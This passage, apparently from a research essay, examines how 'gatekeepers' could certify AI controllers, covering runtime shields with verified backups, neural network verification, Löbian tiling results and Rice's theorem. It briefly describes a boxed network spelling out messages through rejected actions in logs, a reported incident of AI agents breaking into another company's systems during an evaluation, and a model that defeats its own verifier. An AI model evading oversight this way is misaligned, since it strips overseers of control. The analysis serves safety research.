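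Ammann explains in a May 2026 thesis that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. ARIA's programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly through better tools for formal verification. ARIA has moved the £18 million once meant for machine learning to these tools, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA goes further on its programme page and says the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available has been falsified.

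Dalrymple's views have also changed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has lowered his estimate of the chance of AI doom to 5 per cent and turned to an approach based on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts.

These changes weaken the argument that rivals will agree to wait, but they don't affect the restriction's logical advantage. Ammann still lists certified controllers for physical systems among the later applications.

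ARIA's documents have always allowed some AI-proposed changes to the gatekeeper. In the 2024 plan, AI systems help write world models and specifications and suggest patches to the data behind them, and people audit the results. In the 2026 thesis, teams of people and AIs update the world models and specifications. The most capable AI can still be kept in the box as long as weaker systems do the drafting.

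The 2024 plan requires a proof checker that is itself formally verified, and the 2026 thesis calls for keeping it small and trusted. Neither document forbids an AI-written change to the checker or describes how anyone would approve one.

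## The case for approving a trained model together with a permanent runtime check

Even a controller that builds nothing further may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple would leave the network unexplained and surround it with simpler parts whose behaviour a verifier can prove. In the default design he described in the Future of Life Institute interview, a runtime gatekeeper switches to a backup controller whenever the network proposes too risky an action. The backup only keeps the system safe and stable.

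The safety proof must hold for every possible network, including one trained to do as much damage as possible. It therefore also covers anything an untrusted AI may have hidden in the weights, as long as the hidden part can act only through the check. Dalrymple would also let the boxed AI find a different design.

### How the check works

The runtime check depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) work out this set for a small wheeled rover that must stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. The backup first brakes as hard as possible. At speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop.

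The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. Adding the safety margin and another centimetre for obstacles that stick out between two sensors, a rover at full speed is recoverable if its nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 metres. At half speed, 0.26 metres is enough. A rover at full speed 0.3 metres from a wall has left the recoverable set because it can no longer stop outside the margin, even though it hasn't broken any rule yet.

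The runtime gatekeeper has to act before that happens. Write R for the recoverable set, which contains no unsafe states, and ε for the largest acceptable chance of leaving it in one step. Dalrymple's argument is then a proof by induction:

1. The system starts in R.
2. At each step, the gatekeeper calculates an upper bound on the chance that the network's proposed action will take the system out of R.
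3. If this bound is at most ε, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action. The verifier has already proved that, from any state in R, the backup's action leaves R with probability at most ε.
5. Either way, a system that is in R at one step is still in R at the next with probability at least 1 − ε.

The chance of staying in R for n steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the network proposes something dangerous, the system can still switch to the backup in time, because the previous check kept it in a state where the backup works.

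The verifier can prove all this before deployment, but the gatekeeper still has to run the check at every step. Dalrymple explains that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can check every state and action in advance. At each step, the gatekeeper has to check only the current state and the action the network has just proposed.

### How small the bound has to be

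A failure bound of one in a billion per step sounds strict. But a controller that acts ten times a second takes about 315 million steps a year. Its guaranteed chance of staying in R all year is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^315,360,000 ≈ e^(−0.315) ≈ 0.73,

which leaves a chance of failure of up to 27 per cent. To hold that chance to 1 per cent, the designers need a bound of about 3 in 100 billion per step. For the battery controller, with its 35,040 steps a year, one in a billion per step limits the yearly risk to about 0.0035 per cent.

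These are worst-case figures. If most of the network's actions keep the system well inside R, the real risk is much lower, though the proven figures stay the same.

Testing cannot establish bounds this small. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a billion, an engineer would need about three billion steps without a failure, which would take more than nine years at ten steps a second. A bound of 3 in 100 billion would take about 300 years. The bound therefore has to come from the world model, particularly from what it implies about very rare events.

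A fixed per-step bound also gives no guarantee for unlimited operation, because (1 − ε)ⁿ falls towards zero as the number of steps n grows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) avoids this by shrinking the permitted risk at every step, fast enough that the total stays finite. With the paper's suggested sequence and a total risk of 1 per cent, a controller acting ten times a second would have a permitted risk of about 10⁻²⁰ per step after a year. Very few of the network's proposals might pass such a strict check.

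### Why not verify the network itself

The alternative is to prove directly that the network behaves well on every input it might receive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between tools for doing this. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters.

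That is far larger than most controllers, but the questions about it are narrow. Each is whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in one picture could change the network's answer, and a proof about one picture doesn't cover any other. The tools get up to six hours for eighteen of these questions.

A controller needs a property that holds in every state it might reach. The competition includes a set of such problems, called cersyve, in which a tool must confirm a safety certificate for every state within given limits. The networks in this set have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another set tests vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as large language models. These transformers were given fewer layers to make them manageable, which left them with about 70,000 parameters.

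Size is only part of the difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained image classifiers with methods that make them easier to certify. He gave the tool that won this year's competition up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, and it ran out of time on 2,994. One of the classifiers labelled 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly, but the tool could certify its answers for only 66 per cent of them.

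The tools can also be wrong. Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University made the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they include violations in some problems that are deliberately hard to find. These measures test the verifiers but don't prove them sound, so a gatekeeper would need stronger evidence before relying on an AI-written tool.

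A runtime gatekeeper avoids most of this work because it never examines the weights. It also has much less to calculate, since it checks one proposed action in one state.

### Why the proof avoids the tiling problem

Like the limiter described earlier, the runtime gatekeeper does the same calculation however the network chooses its action, so the proof never relies on the network's reasoning. Before deployment, T has to prove this about the check:

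for every state s in R and every action u, if the check accepts u in s, then u takes the system out of R with probability at most ε.

For the rover, the check simulates one step and compares the nearest sensor reading with the stopping distance. T can prove this calculation correct from the program's code and the world model, without the reflection principle.

The problem returns if the runtime gatekeeper also accepts any action that comes with a proof in T of its safety. Accepting such proofs would let a capable network justify actions that the simple calculation rejects. But to approve this gatekeeper in advance, T would have to prove that every action with a safety proof in T is safe, which is the reflection principle again. The designers can avoid this by using only a fixed calculation for the check, or by accepting proofs only in a weaker theory that T can prove sound. Both choices limit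 which good actions the gatekeeper can recognise.

Since the theorem covers every network, it also covers a network whose weights change after approval. The network can rewrite itself any number of times without a new proof, as long as the gatekeeper and backup stay the same and every action still goes through the check.

### Results from shielded learning

In January 2025, Dalrymple described his full design as "mostly theoretical". Its innermost part is much better tested. Researchers have used similar checks, called shields, for years in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

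*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shielding in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. An agent trained with a shield that blocked risky moves learned the task with only a few accidents, while an unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

Goodall's experiments are closer to Dalrymple's design. His shield learns from experience how the system behaves, rather than starting with a full description. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction. When the network proposes an action, the shield predicts the result of taking it once and then handing over to a simple backup for a fixed number of steps. The shield allows the action only if every predicted range of states is safe and the last lies within a region where the backup can hold the system indefinitely.

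Goodall tested this on ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering round obstacles. By the end of training, the shielded system had a measured safety rate of 100 per cent in all ten, averaged over five runs. Two standard methods that limit violations only on average still broke the safety rules, one method in eight tasks and the other in nine.

The shield allowed some violations early in training, when the statistical model was still poorly calibrated. The guarantee applies only if the model's margins of error are right and its predictions closely follow a bell curve. The bell-curve assumption matters most for the very rare events that a one-in-a-billion bound covers, and five runs per task are far too few to test it for such events.

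The shielded system also scored lower in some tasks. When the goal was to move the cart at a target speed while balancing the pole, it scored about 31, while the two less safe methods scored 152 and 171. In the hardest task, which used a hopping robot with eleven state variables, the robot stayed upright and received the full score for doing so, but the shield overruled the network at every step, leaving the backup in control throughout. Goodall attributes the constant overruling to a backup that could stabilise the robot only within a small region.

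How a shield limits risk also matters. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines a common type that blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available, which can let many small risks add up to a large one. In one test, an agent managed a device's power supply under a rule that allowed at most a 1 per cent chance of failure. With this type of shield, it failed 47.9 per cent of the time, as often as with no shield. A shield that kept track of the agent's past choices held the failure rate to 1 per cent and still allowed 79 per cent of its actions.

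Dalrymple's check does limit the total, because ε is a fixed bound on the chance of leaving R. But it will sometimes block an agent that would have stayed within that limit. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can avoid this entirely. In their example, the agent lands in one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers an action that leads to certain disaster. The limit is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. An agent that would take the bad action in only one state stays within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to cause disaster. When the agent is in one state, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other, so it must either block some safe agents or allow some unsafe ones.

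Improving a shield during a run creates a related danger. Suppose the shield starts by blocking both bad actions. If the agent lands in the first state, an update allows the bad action there, because allowing only that one keeps the total risk at 50 per cent. If it lands in the second, an update allows the other bad action for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the agent now reaches disaster from either state. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating the shield only between runs. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) similarly replaces the shield's safe set only after the new set passes a certification test on separate data.

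### Networks that retrain in operation

The Simplex architecture from control engineering, which is older than shielding, combines an unverified controller, a verified backup and a switch between them. In the original version, once the backup takes over, it stays in control until somebody switches the main controller back on.

Phan and colleagues let the main controller, a neural network, learn from its mistakes. While the backup is in charge, the network keeps proposing actions, which are not carried out. A simulation predicts what each one would have done, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, with a large penalty for any action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. The network gets control back once the system is well away from danger. This is a small example of an AI system that changes after approval while its safety proof still holds.

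The rover ran from 10,000 random starting points, and the backup had to take over in 456 of the runs. The resulting retraining updated the network about 71,000 times. The old and new networks then ran without the backup from the same 1,000 starting points. The old network proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and the new one in 8, while the rover reached its target in 865 runs with the old network and 970 with the new one. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less.

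The second test simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 comparison runs, and the retrained network never did.

The runtime check is still needed after retraining, because the retrained rover still proposed unrecoverable actions in 8 runs. Other training methods can leave a network much more dependent on its backup. In a separate test with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous action during training with the backup's action and trained the network on the replacement. Without the backup, networks trained this way made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for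 their own dangerous actions made none. A later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), nevertheless favours retraining on the backup's actions because that doesn't require a simulation.

### What the proof assumes

The induction holds for any network, but it needs three premises about everything around the network.

The first is that every effect the network has goes through the check. The battery controller should have one output, a power level, and no other way to affect anything. In practice, the network also uses electricity, takes a variable amount of time to answer and may leave records. Even a rejected action has an effect if the gatekeeper writes it to a log that an engineer reads, since the network could use a series of rejected actions to spell out a message. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face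 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, is evidence that AI systems can get past barriers their developers relied on. The containment described earlier reduces this risk while the AI is in the box, but the approved controller works outside it.

The second premise is that the world model covers effects on the runtime gatekeeper and on people. The third condition in the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues requires this if those effects matter to safety. Suppose the gatekeeper's computer runs on power from the battery it protects. A sudden discharge might stay within the limits on energy and temperature but cause a voltage dip that restarts the computer. A model that tracks only energy and temperature would classify this action as safe. Effects on people are harder to model. If the network keeps proposing actions that make the backup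 take over when electricity prices are highest, the owner loses money and may decide to loosen the limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will change. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, also criticizes current shields and similar methods because they need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. He argues that those assumptions fail in open-ended settings. The tests above support him to some extent, since the largest model Heck and colleagues tried had about 87,000 states and Goodall's shield struggled with eleven variables.

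The third premise is that the backup works throughout R. This is plausible for a battery, which can usually stop charging, and for a rover, which can stop moving. The artificial pancreas is a harder case because its backup can turn off the pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body. The recoverable set therefore has to exclude states in which that insulin would take the patient's blood sugar too low. For a system that gives advice or publishes software, it is hard to say what the backup should do, because turning the system off prevents further outputs but doesn't undo earlier ones.

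### Actions that build another system

The same difficulty arises when the network's permitted actions include installing another AI system. Installing a new controller at a neighbouring site will probably do no damage in the next tenth of a second, so a gatekeeper that checks only for immediate harm would allow it. The gatekeeper has to check whether the resulting state is recoverable, meaning that the backup could keep everything safe whatever the new controller did later. A backup that controls only the first battery could not do this.

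In the simplest case, the new system runs inside the old one and all its outputs go through the same runtime gatekeeper. The old and new networks then form one larger black box, which the existing proof covers.

If the new system will control another battery, the designers can prove that the shell, which consists of the runtime gatekeeper and the backup, keeps any battery of a certain type within its limits, whatever network is inside the shell. The agent may then install any network, provided that it comes in an exact copy of the shell. The copy can install further systems on the same terms, for any number of generations, though each copy adds its own risk of failure.

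Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because T proves from the shell's code that the shell is safe. The arrangement resembles the program in the chocolate example that accepts only exact copies of itself, except that only the shell must be copied exactly. The networks can therefore improve, while the gatekeeper and the backup stay the same.

The shell also has to account for interactions between sites. Two batteries that share a power line could overload it even if each stays within its own limits, so the gatekeepers would need to divide the line's capacity between the batteries or check their actions together.

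Some of the uses Dalrymple proposes would make this approach harder to apply. They include automating factories, such as ones that make devices to watch for new pathogens on every aircraft in the world. If the factory's controller also wrote the devices' software, the recoverable set would have to account for every aircraft that carried one. A fixed shell might still be enough if each device could only take samples and report results. If the new system is a general agent that chooses its own projects, there may be no fixed calculation that separates its safe actions from its dangerous ones. The gatekeeper's approval would then require some reason to trust how the agent makes its choices.

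## The case for approving systems that must prove their own later choices safe

If an agent must prove each choice safe before acting on it, that would be one reason to trust how it makes choices. The gatekeeper would then only have to establish that the agent must justify each later step to the same standard the gatekeeper applied to the agent. It would not have to foresee what the agent will build.

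### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, presented as a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and costs, and the machine's own initial code. A rewrite happens in three steps:

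1. The searcher produces a candidate rewrite together with a proof.
2. A built-in check tests whether the proof ends in the "target theorem", which states that making this rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If it does, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the value of waiting includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might still find. A machine that has proved the target theorem has therefore proved that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, relative to what the axioms can prove.

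*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", and the parts do correspond to a proposer and a verifier. But a Gödel machine may replace its own verifier. (The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine borrows the name but tests its changes instead of proving them useful.)

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. He argues that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either.

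Fallenstein and Soares object that these unprovable improvements include ordinary ones. Suppose the searcher proposes another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms but finds proofs faster. Much of the new machine's value lies in its later rewrites, which it will make because it has proved them useful. To count those rewrites as benefits, the present machine needs the reflection principle for its own axioms, which Löb's theorem rules out. Humans are better placed than the present machine to judge this proposal, because anyone who believes the axioms can see why the faster machine would help.

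Only six instructions in Schmidhuber's machine can change a proof, and he designed them so that none can insert an incorrect step. This makes each proof valid, but it doesn't give the machine a proof that its theorems are true.

Fallenstein and Soares make more progress with an agent whose fallback is a fixed action, like the battery's safe default schedule. Such an agent can approve a successor if it proves that the successor's default is at least as good as the agent's own, and that whatever else the successor does is at least as good as the successor's default. The agent can often prove the first condition by comparing two known schedules. Proving the second again requires the reflection principle.

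### Payor's new definition of "good"

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* changes what the approver must prove about those later choices. In the chocolate example, a program was good if it and every program in every chain of its successors took the chocolate. Program B, which accepted only programs that T proved good, rejected itself.

Payor's new definition, written here as good′, is:

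good′(X) holds exactly when X takes the chocolate and, for every program Y that X accepts, □good′(Y).

To be good′, a program must accept only successors that T proves good′, rather than only successors that are good. The definition refers to itself only inside the provability operator □, which concerns whether T proves a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. Gödel's technique for self-reference allows such definitions.

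The new gatekeeper-like program, B′, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good′(Y). When somebody offers B′ its own source code, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. B′ accepts itself if T proves good′(B′).
2. By definition, good′(B′) requires that B′ take the chocolate, and its code shows that it does.
3. It also requires that, for every Y that B′ accepts, □good′(Y).
4. But B′ accepts Y exactly when □good′(Y). The requirement is therefore "for every Y, if □good′(Y), then □good′(Y)".
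5. Any statement implies itself, so T proves good′(B′), and B′ accepts itself.

For the original B, the corresponding requirement was "if □good(Y), then good(Y)", which is the reflection principle. The new definition puts a □ on both sides. To certify B, T had to prove that B would reject R, the program that refuses chocolate, and this would have amounted to T proving its own consistency. To certify B′, T only has to prove that if B′ accepted R, there would be a proof that R is good′, which is true by the definition of B′ accepting R.

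Payor sketches a proof that B′ accepts every program that B accepts. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which caused the original problem. B′ also accepts B, even though B does not accept itself.

In the comments, a reader worried that a self-referring definition might have many solutions, so that systems built on different ones would not accept each other. The reader then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. Two teams that write the definition separately but use the same T can therefore build programs that accept each other. Payor credits the idea to someone called Giles, who proposed it 13 years earlier.

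### Why T still has to be sound

T can easily prove good′(B′) because the claim is weak. If T contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, including that R is good′, so B′ would accept R. B′ would still be good′ because R would come with the required proof, even though the next program in the chain would refuse the chocolate.

A person must therefore believe that T is sound before concluding anything about chocolate. Suppose B′ accepts Y₁, which accepts Y₂, which accepts Y₃.

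1. Since B′ accepted Y₁, T proves good′(Y₁). If T is sound, Y₁ really is good′.
2. So Y₁ takes the chocolate, and T proves good′(Y₂).
3. If T is sound, Y₂ really is good′. So Y₂ takes the chocolate, and T proves good′(Y₃).

The argument extends to every generation in the chain. It uses soundness once per generation, but always of the same T, so the theories don't run out as they did in the descending series. Without soundness, one learns only that T proves that Y₁ takes the chocolate, that T proves that T proves that Y₂ does, and so on, with one more layer of proof for each generation.

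B′ also refuses at least one successor that it ought to accept. Consider a program C that takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves that a proof of good′(Y) exists, even if nobody has written that proof out. Such a program could be useful, because a short argument can sometimes establish that an enormous proof exists. If T is sound, C is as safe as B′. But good′(C) requires that, for every Y:

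if □□good′(Y), then □good′(Y).

If Y is R, T can show from R's code that R isn't good′, so a proof of good′(R) would make T inconsistent. The requirement then becomes "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves that it is inconsistent, which a sound theory never does. B′ therefore rejects C.

Payor calls the repair brittle because it relied on adding an extra □ to the definition at exactly the point where the successor was about to search for a proof. One could let B′ use as many layers of □ as it needs, but he suspects this amounts to assuming a finite number of levels of soundness. He tentatively suggests that a proof of fixed length can show that each future choice will come with its own proof, but cannot show that all future proofs, whatever their length, are sound.

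Other definitions can also produce a program that accepts itself. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes that X accept Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step by refusing the chocolate, in two by accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. Someone the post calls Wei suggested that X accept Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. If a gatekeeper used Wei's rule, no later system could approve anything the first would have blocked. Both rules are safe only if Peano arithmetic is sound.

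The same post describes a rule that sounds just as reasonable but fails completely. Under this rule, X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Suppose X accepted R. X would then be a loser, so "if X is a winner, then R is a winner" would be true, because its first half would be false. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves the statement itself, and X accepts R. A gatekeeper could fail in the same way if it released a new system whenever it could prove "if this gatekeeper is safe, the new system is safe".

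### What the gatekeeper would certify

Suppose the agent that runs the battery may also install controllers at neighbouring sites after checking their certificates itself. Under the original specification, the gatekeeper would have to prove that all those batteries stay within their limits. Under a specification modelled on good′, it would have to prove that:

- the agent's own commands keep its battery within the limits, and
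- the agent installs a controller only with a proof in T that the controller meets this same specification.

The gatekeeper can prove that the agent's later outputs will carry certificates by checking the code that guards the install command. It doesn't need to predict what the agent will invent.

It has not proved that the neighbouring batteries will stay below 45 °C. The engineers who act on the certificate infer that themselves, because they believe what T proves. The gatekeeper could make this extra premise explicit, since T can prove the conditional statement "if everything T proves good′ is good′, then every controller in the chain keeps its battery within the limits". People would then decide whether to accept the condition.

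The engineers already rely on the theory T when they release a schedule. But the schedule's proof exists when they decide, so they could first examine it with a second checker based on a different theory. When they approve the agent, they accept in advance every proof that it or its successors will ever find, and a capable system might look for proofs that exploit a flaw in T. They also rely on the world model in a new way, because a controller that the agent installs in five years may run a battery that nobody had designed when they approved the agent.

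### Parametric polymorphism

Payor leaves all the trust in T to people outside the system. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism builds some of it into the theory. The starting point is again the series of theories in which each can vouch for the one below. Rather than choosing a level such as 7 or 1,000, the designers leave it as an unspecified whole number κ. The agent's theory, T_κ, consists of T and the following principle for every claim φ:

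if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Relying on a proof still uses up one level. But the successor can use the same theory as its parent, with the same unspecified κ, so its theory is no weaker.

In a simplified version of the battery example, the agent acts only if T_κ proves that its action will keep the battery within its limits for the next κ days, including today. The agent is considering whether to hand control to an exact copy of itself tomorrow.

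1. Tomorrow, the copy will act only if T_κ proves that its action keeps the battery safe for κ days from then.
2. If κ is more than zero, the added principle implies that the battery will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
3. The agent can prove directly that the battery will be safe today.
4. The battery will therefore be safe for κ days from today. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove.

This is the proof the agent needed, so it may hand over control to its copy. Tomorrow the copy can use the same argument about its own copy. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because a proof of φ(κ) yields only φ(κ − 1), not φ(κ) itself.

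People who trust T can see that the argument works for any value of κ, so they can conclude that the battery will be safe for any number of days. The agent can conclude from this argument only that the battery will be safe for κ days, and it doesn't know what κ is.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a related result, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next can be trusted about claims that some checkable condition holds at every time step, such as "the battery never exceeds 9 MWh." The result does not cover claims that something will eventually happen, such as "the battery will eventually be full." Claims of that kind caused the procrastination paradox, in which every version of the agent relied on a later one to press the button.

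In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of this idea in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They built a copy of the logic inside itself. An earlier theorem showed that whatever the inner copy proves is true of any collection of mathematical objects it describes. Their program constructs such a collection to match the objects of the outer logic, so a proof in the inner copy establishes a fact in the outer one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this works for statements of a certain kind.

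The outer logic needs an extra assumption to do this, roughly that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The inner copy cannot use that assumption again, so the basic method works for only one generation. To cover a system that keeps replacing itself, including the part that does the replacing, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. This is much more than ordinary mathematics needs to assume, and the engineers would have to accept it without proof.

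### Replacing proofs with probabilities

A reader of Payor's post asked whether the approver could accept a proof that each new generation is very probably good, provided the permitted risk shrinks fast enough across generations to keep the total small. The permitted risk in Goodall's shield shrinks this way from step to step. Payor agreed that a realistic system might need something like this, but asked why anyone would trust the probabilities on questions of safety.

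The best answer he knew of was logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities behave like prices in a market that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. Payor describes a self-trust result for such a system. Suppose it learns that its future self will assign probability p to a claim X. In the limit, its present probability for X, given that information, approaches p:

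P_now(X, given that P_later(X) = p) ≈ p.

This is a probabilistic counterpart of the reflection principle, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it, but it holds only in the limit. Payor points out that the system can still go wrong, and that the theory guarantees only a finite number of such errors over an infinite run. A gatekeeper needs assurance that the probabilities are reliable on the day it approves an agent, and one of those errors could easily fall on that day. The method is also far too slow for practical use.

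*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch an answer for agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents, though Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles.

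Demski and his co-authors study versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges every choice by the beliefs it started with, whatever it has observed since. An ordinary agent may want to restrict its future self because it expects to learn things and then choose differently. An updateless agent has less reason to, since its future self will still judge by the original beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft that builds on this work, states the main theorem: whatever such an agent observes, no action that modifies the agent has higher expected utility than the best action that leaves it unchanged.

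The theorem assumes that the agent has coherent initial beliefs and is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The second assumption removes most of a gatekeeper's problem, because an omniscient agent could work out what any successor would do, however clever it was. Fallenstein and Soares had criticised the standard model of rational choice for the same reason.

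The theorem also concerns what the agent prefers, and an agent with a harmful goal could satisfy it. To use the theorem in a certificate, the gatekeeper would need separate evidence that the preserved goal is safe.

The unsigned draft argues, without relying on omniscience, that under further assumptions the expected gain from self-modification shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. But an average can tend to zero even if the agent never stops making serious mistakes. An agent that made one on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number would make 1,000 in the first million days, and they would still become rare enough for the average to tend to zero. One of the draft's variants also requires the agent to explore its environment, which could mean trying actions that a gatekeeper exists to block.

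*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the position that a consistent system cannot fully certify its successor, and it requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

### Whether the Löbian obstacle still matters

Some researchers have doubted from early on that the obstacle would affect real systems. In an exchange with Fallenstein, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, pointed out that an AI can choose successors that are easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the world's possible states into a finite number of regions and list every move between regions that the successor might cause. A computer could then check the whole list. Engineers already use such methods on complicated programs. Steinhardt argued that if the naive proof strategy fails, researchers should look for a better one before developing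 a new branch of logic to rescue it.

Fallenstein replied that this would work for the first successor but not for the millionth. Today's designers cannot reason in detail about a system designed by a much more intelligent one, so they have to argue that it will be safe because its predecessor builds only safe systems. Each AI along the way needs to be able to make the same argument. Fallenstein also thought ordinary careful reasoning would be too unreliable for so many changes. If each of a billion changes independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent. But Fallenstein admitted having no concrete example of a real-world AI that runs into the obstacle, since nobody could yet write one down.

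The two arguments apply to different outputs. Steinhardt's argument covers the battery controllers, which the proposer can design to suit the verifier, and would also cover any agent inside a fixed shell. Fallenstein's argument becomes important when the agent designs other agents and the original gatekeeper no longer checks them.

Demski still works on tiling but has since lost interest in the Löbian approach. He considers the probabilistic results strong enough and thinks their solutions look less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than require a proof of safety for every action. He still thinks tiling is essential, because an AI that has no good reason to trust itself may have a motive to modify itself in ways that remove its safety guarantees.

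His change of view gives a gatekeeper only limited help. Guaranteed-safe AI requires a certificate for whatever the gatekeeper releases, so somebody would still have to prove in T that a particular agent satisfies the assumptions of a probabilistic theorem. That proof wouldn't run into Löb's theorem, as long as it didn't depend on the agent's later proofs being true. But one of the assumptions is logical omniscience, which no real agent has.

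Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. Suppose two agents share a power line, and each will limit its charging only if it can prove that the other will too. If the agents are copies of the same program, Löb's theorem can show that both will find such a proof, even though each agent's choice depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and shows that such a program cooperates with its copy if the permitted length is large enough. The length required is still unclear, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the increase in proof length as an open problem. Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem for this purpose with a simpler result of Payor's, which states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves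 φ.

Another researcher asked Demski whether designers could avoid full self-modification by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it trains becomes very powerful. Demski answered that if people don't know what algorithm a trained system is running, they can't rule out that it contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. This is also a problem for Payor's method, which requires identifying every point where a program accepts a successor. That point is explicit in the code of B′, but a trained network has no such line, so its designers would have to put a proof checker around every channel through which it could create or change another system.

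## The case that no gatekeeper can certify a general, self-changing system

Payor's repair and the fixed shell both reduce what the gatekeeper must prove about later systems. Some researchers think no such method can work for an AI that is both general and free to rewrite itself. Their argument comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a program can answer.

### Rice's theorem

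In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice considered yes-or-no questions about what programs do. He proved that if the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover questions about how the code is written, such as how many lines it has.

"Is this program safe?" is a question of the kind Rice considered. To see why nobody can answer it for every battery controller, take any program H, which may eventually stop or may run for ever. Then build a controller, Q, that works as follows:

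1. It follows the safe default schedule.
2. Every quarter-hour, it runs one more step of H in the background.
3. If H ever stops, it charges the battery past 9 MWh.

Q is safe exactly when H runs forever. A checker that worked for every controller could therefore determine, for every H, whether H ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty using an AI model that contains a copy of its own verifier. The model runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if it is "unsafe", so the verdict is always wrong.

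Allowing a small chance of failure doesn't help, because Q either overcharges the battery or never does. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims more generally that impossibility results about perfect safety still hold when designers allow a small error.

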